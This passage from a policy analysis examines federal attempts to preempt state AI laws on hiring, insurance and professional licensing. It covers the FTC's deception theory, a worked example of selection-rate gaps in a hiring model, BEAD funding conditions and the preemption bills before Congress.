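The list does not include a general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. This omission weakens the Justice Department's case, because an employer can explain a rejection without knowing anyone's race. Challengers would do better to argue that the law compels speech, though courts usually let states require factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial services.

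Weiser's office published draft rules on 11 August. They specify what an employer must tell a rejected applicant, who may carry out the human review and what records to keep (Fisher Phillips, *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, 2026). The draft also offers two tests for when the law covers a tool, and the choice between them could determine whether some of the most common recruiting software is covered.

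Under a revised draft issued on 6 October, the state would now presume that a tool "materially influenced" a decision if its output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome agreed with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. A recruiter who independently reached the same conclusion as the software would indeed trigger the presumption, but the employer could rebut it with evidence of independent review. Without any presumption, a company could avoid the law by having someone approve the software's choices with little scrutiny.

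The Chamber also wants at least twelve months to comply after the state publishes final rules. Weiser's office has offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." Technology and banking groups raised similar concerns about timing at the October hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

The only activity in the lawsuit between April and mid-November 2026 was a lawyer's withdrawal. State law requires Weiser to adopt the rules before 1 January 2027. If he waits until 31 December, xAI will have until 28 January to seek an injunction, and the new law will be in force for at least several weeks before he can enforce it. xAI will probably need to amend its complaint, since most of its objections concern provisions that Colorado has replaced.

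### The FTC's deception theory

The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comment on the policy statement that section 7 of the order had demanded. The proposal, which it released on 1 July, names Colorado's revised law as a possible source of deception. The argument has five steps, based on the account in Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026):

1. AI companies represent, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to meet users' objectives faithfully and accurately, within technical limits.
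2. Reasonable consumers therefore expect outputs free of undisclosed ideological aims.
3. A company that deliberately steers its system towards such an aim deceives them, in violation of section 5 of the FTC Act. Errors that result from the technology's limits do not count.
4. A company cannot defend the deception by saying that it was trying to comply with state law.
5. A state law that requires such deception conflicts with section 5, so federal law impliedly preempts it.

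Critics dispute the first two steps on technical grounds. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that developers make subjective choices at every stage of training, so there is no unaltered model to measure distortion against. They accept that accuracy has a clear meaning in medical diagnosis, but say it is much less clear when software evaluates job applications.

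The FTC can reasonably reply that it needs no neutral model for comparison and only has to show that a company built something different from what it told customers. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* similarly reads the legal analysis as covering claims about AI models, not the statements they produce. But that makes the theory much narrower. As Free Press (2026) notes, the FTC would have to prove a material, misleading claim in each case. A vendor that advertises its hiring tool as adjusted for fairness has already told customers about the adjustment.

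The same three groups also object on free-speech grounds. They compare the proposal to an agency making newspapers either change their editorial practices or carry a disclaimer about their slant, and they rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court ruling on social media platforms' choices about content. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to answer that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. xAI also cites *Moody* in its suit against Colorado. The administration has sided with xAI, whose free-speech argument could also limit the FTC if it succeeded.

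On the fourth step, EPIC argues in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that obeying a consumer-protection law is not deceptive, and that breaking one is more likely to be. The FTC's position seems stronger here, because a company's motive does not change whether it has misled its customers.

The fifth step is the weakest. The FTC accepts, as Bullock had argued, that disclosure can prevent deception, so a company can obey both the state law and section 5. The disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent, and a line in the terms of service might not be enough. Arnold & Porter suggest that the FTC could instead argue that laws like Colorado's are an obstacle to federal policy, because they push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. To accept that argument, a court would have to conclude that Congress meant a general ban on deception to displace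 state discrimination law as well, which is unlikely because Title VII expressly preserves most of that law.

Civil-rights and consumer groups asked the FTC to withdraw its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed at the end of August 2026.

### A hiring model with a gap in selection rates

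Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs, and a model scores each on predicted performance. The employer interviews everyone who scores above 70, which means 200 men (40 per cent) and 120 women (24 per cent). Women pass at 0.6 times the men's rate. New York's audit would include that ratio. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

The employer could lower the pass mark to 60 for everyone. If 240 men and 200 women then pass, the ratio rises to 0.83. This doesn't change anyone's score, so it doesn't alter any output, truthful or not.

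Or the vendor could look for the cause. Perhaps the model deducts points for career breaks, which turn out to be a poor predictor of performance in this job. Removing that input changes the scores and may make them more accurate. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of assuming that any attempt to reduce bias makes a system less accurate, an assumption that would be false in this case.

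The FTC has a better case if the vendor retrains the model to narrow the gap and accepts somewhat less accurate predictions. One applicant's score might fall from 72 to 68. Both scores are estimates, so "truthful" is the wrong word for either. But an employer who paid for the most accurate estimate available did not get it, and the vendor's silence about the change could be deceptive. The vendor can solve the problem by telling the employer. The FTC might also consider applicants' expectations, though few applicants would know enough about the score to have any about how the vendor produced it.

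Finally, the vendor could add ten points to every woman's score. This is the clearest example of altering an output for a social purpose. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Title VII would invalidate a state law that required such adjustments, regardless of any FTC action.

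None of the state and city rules above requires any of these changes. Even in Illinois, where the gap could make the employer liable, the employer can stop using the tool instead.

### Licensed professions

For the professions, the most useful test is a principle in the legislative framework, the White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress. Under this principle, states should not unduly burden the use of AI for activity that would be lawful without AI. It has no legal force unless Congress enacts it, but it indicates which professional rules the administration would like to displace.

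Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it. The act also limits how those professionals use AI. They may use it for administrative work such as scheduling and, with the client's written consent, for help with recorded sessions. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, conduct therapy or detect clients' emotions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000.

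The ban on unlicensed practice is consistent with the framework's principle, because selling therapy without a licence is unlawful in Illinois even when no AI is involved. A chatbot company would argue that its product offers emotional support, which a friend or a self-help book may lawfully provide. The outcome would then depend largely on how the company marketed the product and what the product actually did.

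The limits on licensed therapists, the people best qualified to supervise the software, are more open to challenge. Their work is lawful without AI, so restricting the use of AI for it is the kind of burden the principle describes, and the only remaining question is whether the burden is undue. Some of the limits have close equivalents outside AI. A therapist could not hand treatment decisions to an unlicensed assistant, so a rule against handing them to a chatbot adds little. The ban on using AI to detect emotions is harder to defend this way, because reading a client's emotions is an ordinary part of a therapist's job.

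California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, is safer from federal challenge. It extends the state's existing ban on falsely claiming a health-care licence to companies that develop or deploy AI. They may not use titles, phrases or design features that suggest a licensed person is giving the advice when nobody licensed is. The law does not stop a chatbot from answering medical questions. Pretending to be a doctor is already unlawful without AI, and it is a clear example of the deception that the FTC exists to prevent.

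From January 2027, Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act of May 2026 prohibits operators from representing a chatbot's output as equivalent to any licensed professional service, including those outside health care. The harder cases involve fiction, such as when a user asks a chatbot to play a lawyer in a story. According to the Colorado Department of Law, under the draft rules these cases depend on what a reasonable user would believe, which is close to the FTC's standard for deception.

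Professional bodies backed some of these laws before the order. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers supported the therapy act, and the California Medical Association co-sponsored AB 489. Their members have an interest in limiting competition from chatbots, but they also see the harm when patients follow bad advice.

The framework's principle also divides the hiring rules. Illinois's ban on discriminatory results mostly survives, because discrimination is also unlawful when a human recruiter does it. New York City's audit requirement applies to software but not to interviewers, who may be just as biased, so it burdens the use of AI specifically. Colorado's new right to human review has the same weakness, because applicants rejected by a person have no matching right to a second opinion.

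## Federal money, proposals to Congress and how states responded

The order's funding conditions could pressure even a state whose hiring or insurance rule would survive a lawsuit. Section 5(a) covers one broadband programme, but section 5(b) could apply to discretionary grants from every federal agency.

### The two funding conditions

Congress created the BEAD programme in 2021, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs it. In June 2025, as Bullock recounts, NTIA withdrew its approval of states' plans to use the money for anything besides building networks. It also made them rerun their bidding with an emphasis on the lowest price. About $21 billion was left over. The original rules would have let states spend leftover money on workforce training, telehealth, cybersecurity and digital literacy, according to StateScoop's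 *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*.

Under section 5(a), NTIA must issue a policy notice that makes states on the Commerce list ineligible for these non-deployment funds. Wisconsin would lose roughly $300 million but keep its money for building networks. The order does not say how a state could become eligible again, such as by repealing the law or suspending enforcement.

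Section 5(b) is broader but less definite. It tells agencies to decide whether they may attach conditions to discretionary grants, where the agency has some choice over who receives the money. That excludes Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes and the largest source of federal money for states.

The conditions under section 5(b) require a state to promise not to pass an AI law or not to enforce an existing one. They can cover any AI law that conflicts with the order's policy, including one that the Task Force has challenged in court, whether or not it is on the Commerce list. An agency could therefore have cited Colorado's original AI Act as soon as the Justice Department joined the lawsuit against it.

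A state may find it hard to promise not to enforce a law. A governor who wants a transport grant may have no power to bind an independently elected attorney general or insurance commissioner. The promise also might not stop a rejected job applicant from suing an employer under a state law that allows private suits.

### Limits on federal spending conditions

In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold five per cent of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The Court said that conditions on federal funds must promote the general welfare, be clear enough for states to know what they are accepting, relate to the purpose of the spending and not require anything unconstitutional. It added that financial pressure could at some point become compulsion.

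The Supreme Court found compulsion in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). Congress had threatened to take away all existing Medicaid money from states that refused to expand Medicaid. That money made up more than 10 per cent of an average state's budget, while the drinking-age penalty had put at risk less than half of one per cent of South Dakota's budget.

Wisconsin's $300 million is about 0.3 per cent of its two-year budget of roughly $111 billion, so a claim of compulsion would almost certainly fail. Such a claim might have a better chance against section 5(b) if many agencies imposed the same condition at once.

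The clarity requirement is a bigger problem for the government. The 2021 broadband statute does not mention AI, and states joined the programme years before Trump signed the order. The government could answer that NTIA has not yet offered any state an agreement for non-deployment money, so each state would see the condition before accepting. That answers the objection about timing, but the Court has looked for clear terms in what Congress enacted, and a notice from NTIA cannot supply them.

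The condition must also relate to broadband. The order tells NTIA to explain how a "fragmented State regulatory landscape for AI" threatens networks built with BEAD money and the growth of AI applications that need fast connections. *Dole* did not require a close connection, since a drinking age affects highways only through how drivers behave. If a state wanted to spend leftover money on telehealth, its limits on AI therapy would have some connection to the grant. It is much harder to see how auditing hiring software or testing car insurance prices affects whether a rural house gets broadband.

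All these limits apply to conditions that Congress imposes. An agency that imposes a condition must also show that Congress gave it the power to do so. In 2018 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against an earlier Trump order that withheld grants from cities refusing to help with immigration enforcement, because Congress had not authorised the condition. The government relied on a phrase limiting the order to what the law allowed, but the court held that this wording did not make the order lawful. Section 5(a) of the AI order contains a similar phrase.

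The government's best answer is that the broadband statute lists permitted uses of the money and lets the head of NTIA approve others that are necessary for the programme's goals. If NTIA can approve a use, it can presumably refuse one, and no state has an automatic right to spend its savings on digital literacy. But that is a power to judge projects, and little in the statute suggests that Congress meant to let NTIA use a Wisconsin law on another subject as a reason to refuse the state a project that it approves for Iowa.

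NTIA may also face a procedural obstacle. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NTIA should have submitted its June 2025 rule changes to Congress before they took effect. Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA’s BEAD ‘Benefit of the Bargain’ Rule* (2025) warns investors that the missed submission and the AI condition each increase the other's risks. NTIA would probably also have to send Congress any notice that took eligibility away from some states.

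California is already disputing a comparable condition. Under terms the administration updated in November 2025, states that take BEAD money must stop enforcing net neutrality rules, which require providers to treat all websites and apps equally, and rules that affect broadband prices. California was the last state to accept. According to Johnson (2026), in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*, it took $1.4 billion on 3 November 2026 to connect 270,000 people, while promising to stand by its own laws. The advocacy group Public Knowledge had estimated that accepting the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion by 2040.

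California's utilities commission wrote to Commerce that the BEAD grant terms were vague and did not override state law. Two days later, Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, reported that NTIA gave the letter little weight. If the dispute reaches court, it could show how far NTIA can use a grant agreement to suspend a state's law. Even a win for NTIA would not settle whether it can do the same to state AI laws, because net neutrality rules, unlike AI laws, directly govern the networks that the money pays for.

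### What the agencies delivered

Commerce's list of onerous AI laws and the broadband notice both missed their 11 March 2026 deadline and had still not appeared by 22 June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. There appears to have been no reliable report of the list's publication by early December, although some web pages wrongly state that Commerce published it in March.

NTIA did issue a broadband notice on 3 September, but it opened a new round of bidding for places that still lacked service and had not been eligible before. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) mentions no AI condition in the notice, and neither does StateScoop's account or Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). Broadband Breakfast expected later guidance to specify which states could not have the remaining money because of onerous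 AI laws.

NTIA wants to know what the new round will cost before it issues the later guidance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). The schedule allows up to 97 days to settle which locations qualify, 90 for bidding and 90 for NTIA's approval, so the wait could last until June 2027, counting from 3 September.

The new round also reduces the amount that the AI condition can affect, because money spent on networks no longer counts as non-deployment money. A research institute at New York Law School estimated that the round would cost between $5.6 billion and $9.3 billion, leaving roughly $12 billion to $15 billion of the $21 billion. If Wisconsin's share shrank proportionally, the state would have about $170 million to $220 million at stake instead of $300 million.

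The delay also weakens the threat because, until NTIA releases any non-deployment money, a state with an onerous AI law is no worse off than its neighbours. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee in February that the money would still go to the states (Community Networks, *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD ‘Non Deployment Funds’*). The administration is under pressure from its own party to release it. In late September, the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy joined four senators from the Democratic caucus in asking for the guidance (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). By then, Commerce had repeatedly set and missed deadlines (Roll Call, *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds*, 2026).

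No agency is known to have made a grant depend on a state's AI laws under section 5(b).

The FCC's proceeding on a federal disclosure standard is waiting for Commerce's list, since its 90 days start only when the list is published. After Trump signed the order, FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the commission would open the proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported. In a separate inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks, begun that September, the FCC had also asked about state AI laws. EPIC (2026) and two other advocacy groups responded that Congress had given the commission no power to preempt those laws.

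### The White House's exemptions

The legislative framework, the order's only product aimed at Congress, came out on 20 March 2026. It is four pages long, and Axios describes it as more a list of priorities than a detailed plan. Under it, Congress would preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens, with exemptions that differ from the order's.

Both documents would leave states free to regulate their own purchase and use of AI. On data centres, the order exempts laws on AI infrastructure generally, while the framework mainly protects local zoning. The order exempts all child-safety laws, while the framework protects generally applicable laws that safeguard children. Under the framework, a state could still apply its ban on sexual images of children to images made with AI, but a law written only for children's chatbots is less clearly protected.

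The framework's main addition is an exemption for generally applicable laws, including anti-fraud and consumer protection laws. It does not name insurance, employment or professional licensing, so whether rules in those fields are exempt would depend heavily on what "generally applicable" means. The natural reading is that a law qualifies if it applies whether or not anyone uses AI.

On that reading, an insurance statute against unfairly discriminatory rates would survive because it applies however an insurer sets its prices. An opponent could object that a law for one industry is not general, but that definition would put almost every consumer law in doubt. Colorado's 2021 insurance statute is at greater risk because it singles out external consumer data and the algorithms that use them. The McCarran-Ferguson Act might still protect it if Congress passed an AI law that did not specifically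 relate to insurance.

Employment rules would split the same way. Ordinary discrimination law would apply to an employer whose software rejects too many women. California's regulations could plausibly survive because they explain how an existing discrimination law applies to automated systems. Illinois's duty to tell workers about AI and New York City's audit requirement exist only because of AI, so neither is generally applicable.

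Licensing laws are the state rules most likely to survive under the framework. A statute that reserves medicine or law for licensed people applies to everyone without a licence, so an AI company selling the same service would not be exempt. That reasoning would not protect Illinois's limits on how licensed therapists use AI, and the framework's separate test, whether an activity would be lawful without AI, counts against several of those limits.

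### Bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would preempt state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The preemption would cover state regulation "specifically targeting artificial intelligence model development", according to the Washington Legal Foundation's quotation from the draft. The draft preserves generally applicable laws and laws on what happens after deployment, including the "use of any artificial intelligence system, product, or service".

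This would protect far more state law than the White House framework would. An insurer pricing a policy, an employer screening applicants and a therapist drafting a treatment plan are all using AI, so a state could write AI rules specifically for each of them. New York City's audit requirement, which is at risk under the framework, would survive. It is less clear whether states could impose duties on the companies that make the tools. Colorado's new law requires developers to document their products for the businesses that use them. That could count as a condition of offering a product, which the draft allows, or as regulation of how a company develops a model. The NAIC's planned register for vendors of insurance models raises the same question, though registration has more to do with selling a product than designing it.

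Even this limited preemption met opposition from both sides of the usual divide over AI safety. A House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft as a basis for talks. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Anthropic, an AI company that such a law would regulate, argued that courts should resolve any ambiguity about preemption in favour of the states.

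A March draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would preempt state laws that conflict with its provisions, so its effect on the three fields would depend on what they cover. A bill from Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, would give a federal AI standards centre a permanent basis in law and have it help agencies write voluntary best practices. The Washington Legal Foundation expects this to let agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation. That seems doubtful, because state rules rarely conflict with voluntary guidance.

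In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with federal power to block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws. A duty of care for developers is a poor substitute for a rule about hiring or insurance, so if the override reached those rules, it would leave a gap.

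By 4 December the leading proposals had moved away from preemption. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three in "The strongest AI bills yet": Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None would override stronger state laws. All three concern the most advanced models, so they would have little effect on insurance, employment or licensing rules. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that many people called the November elections a "blue tidal wave". The results probably make a broad override harder to pass in the next Congress.

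### The states' response

Officials of both parties opposed federal preemption. Days before Trump signed the order, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that an executive order cannot preempt state legislation. On 17 December 2025, 23 attorneys general wrote to the FCC to oppose preemption of state AI laws through its existing inquiry. They argued that the commission lacked the authority and that preemption would harm the states. Robinson+Cole's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* lists Utah and Tennessee, which both have Republican attorneys general, among the signatories. In his own statement the next day, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the administration of a pattern of limiting states' ability to protect residents.

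Nor did every Democrat object to a federal override. Jared Polis of Colorado had asked for one, though from Congress.

State legislatures kept passing AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act within ten days of the order, and Colorado replaced its AI Act with a narrower one in May 2026. In June 2026, ABC News reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to. California had the most to lose if the order worked, because it has enacted more AI regulation since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

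The administration had more influence when it dealt with legislators directly. Axios reported that the White House was intervening in Republican states to change AI bills it disliked, and called the result an "ad-hoc, whack-a-mole approach". In February 2026 the White House told Utah's legislators that it opposed HB 286, a Republican's bill on transparency for AI developers, and the bill did not become law. It may have failed for other reasons, but Republican legislators have more reason than Democrats to worry about pressure from Trump's White House.

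Money should make that difference larger. Bullock cites the conservative commentators Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who argued during the 2025 fight over a moratorium that small, rural, conservative states need BEAD funds while California and New York can afford to refuse them. If they are right, section 5 would mostly deter states that already agree with the administration on many other issues. But California, a rich state that strongly objected to the terms, still took its $1.4 billion, which is some evidence against their argument.

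A state challenging section 5 in court would struggle to show an injury until Commerce listed its law or an agency refused it a grant. If NTIA published a notice naming Wisconsin among the ineligible states, Wisconsin could point to a specific sum it stood to lose and ask a court to set the notice aside without having to defend its AI law.
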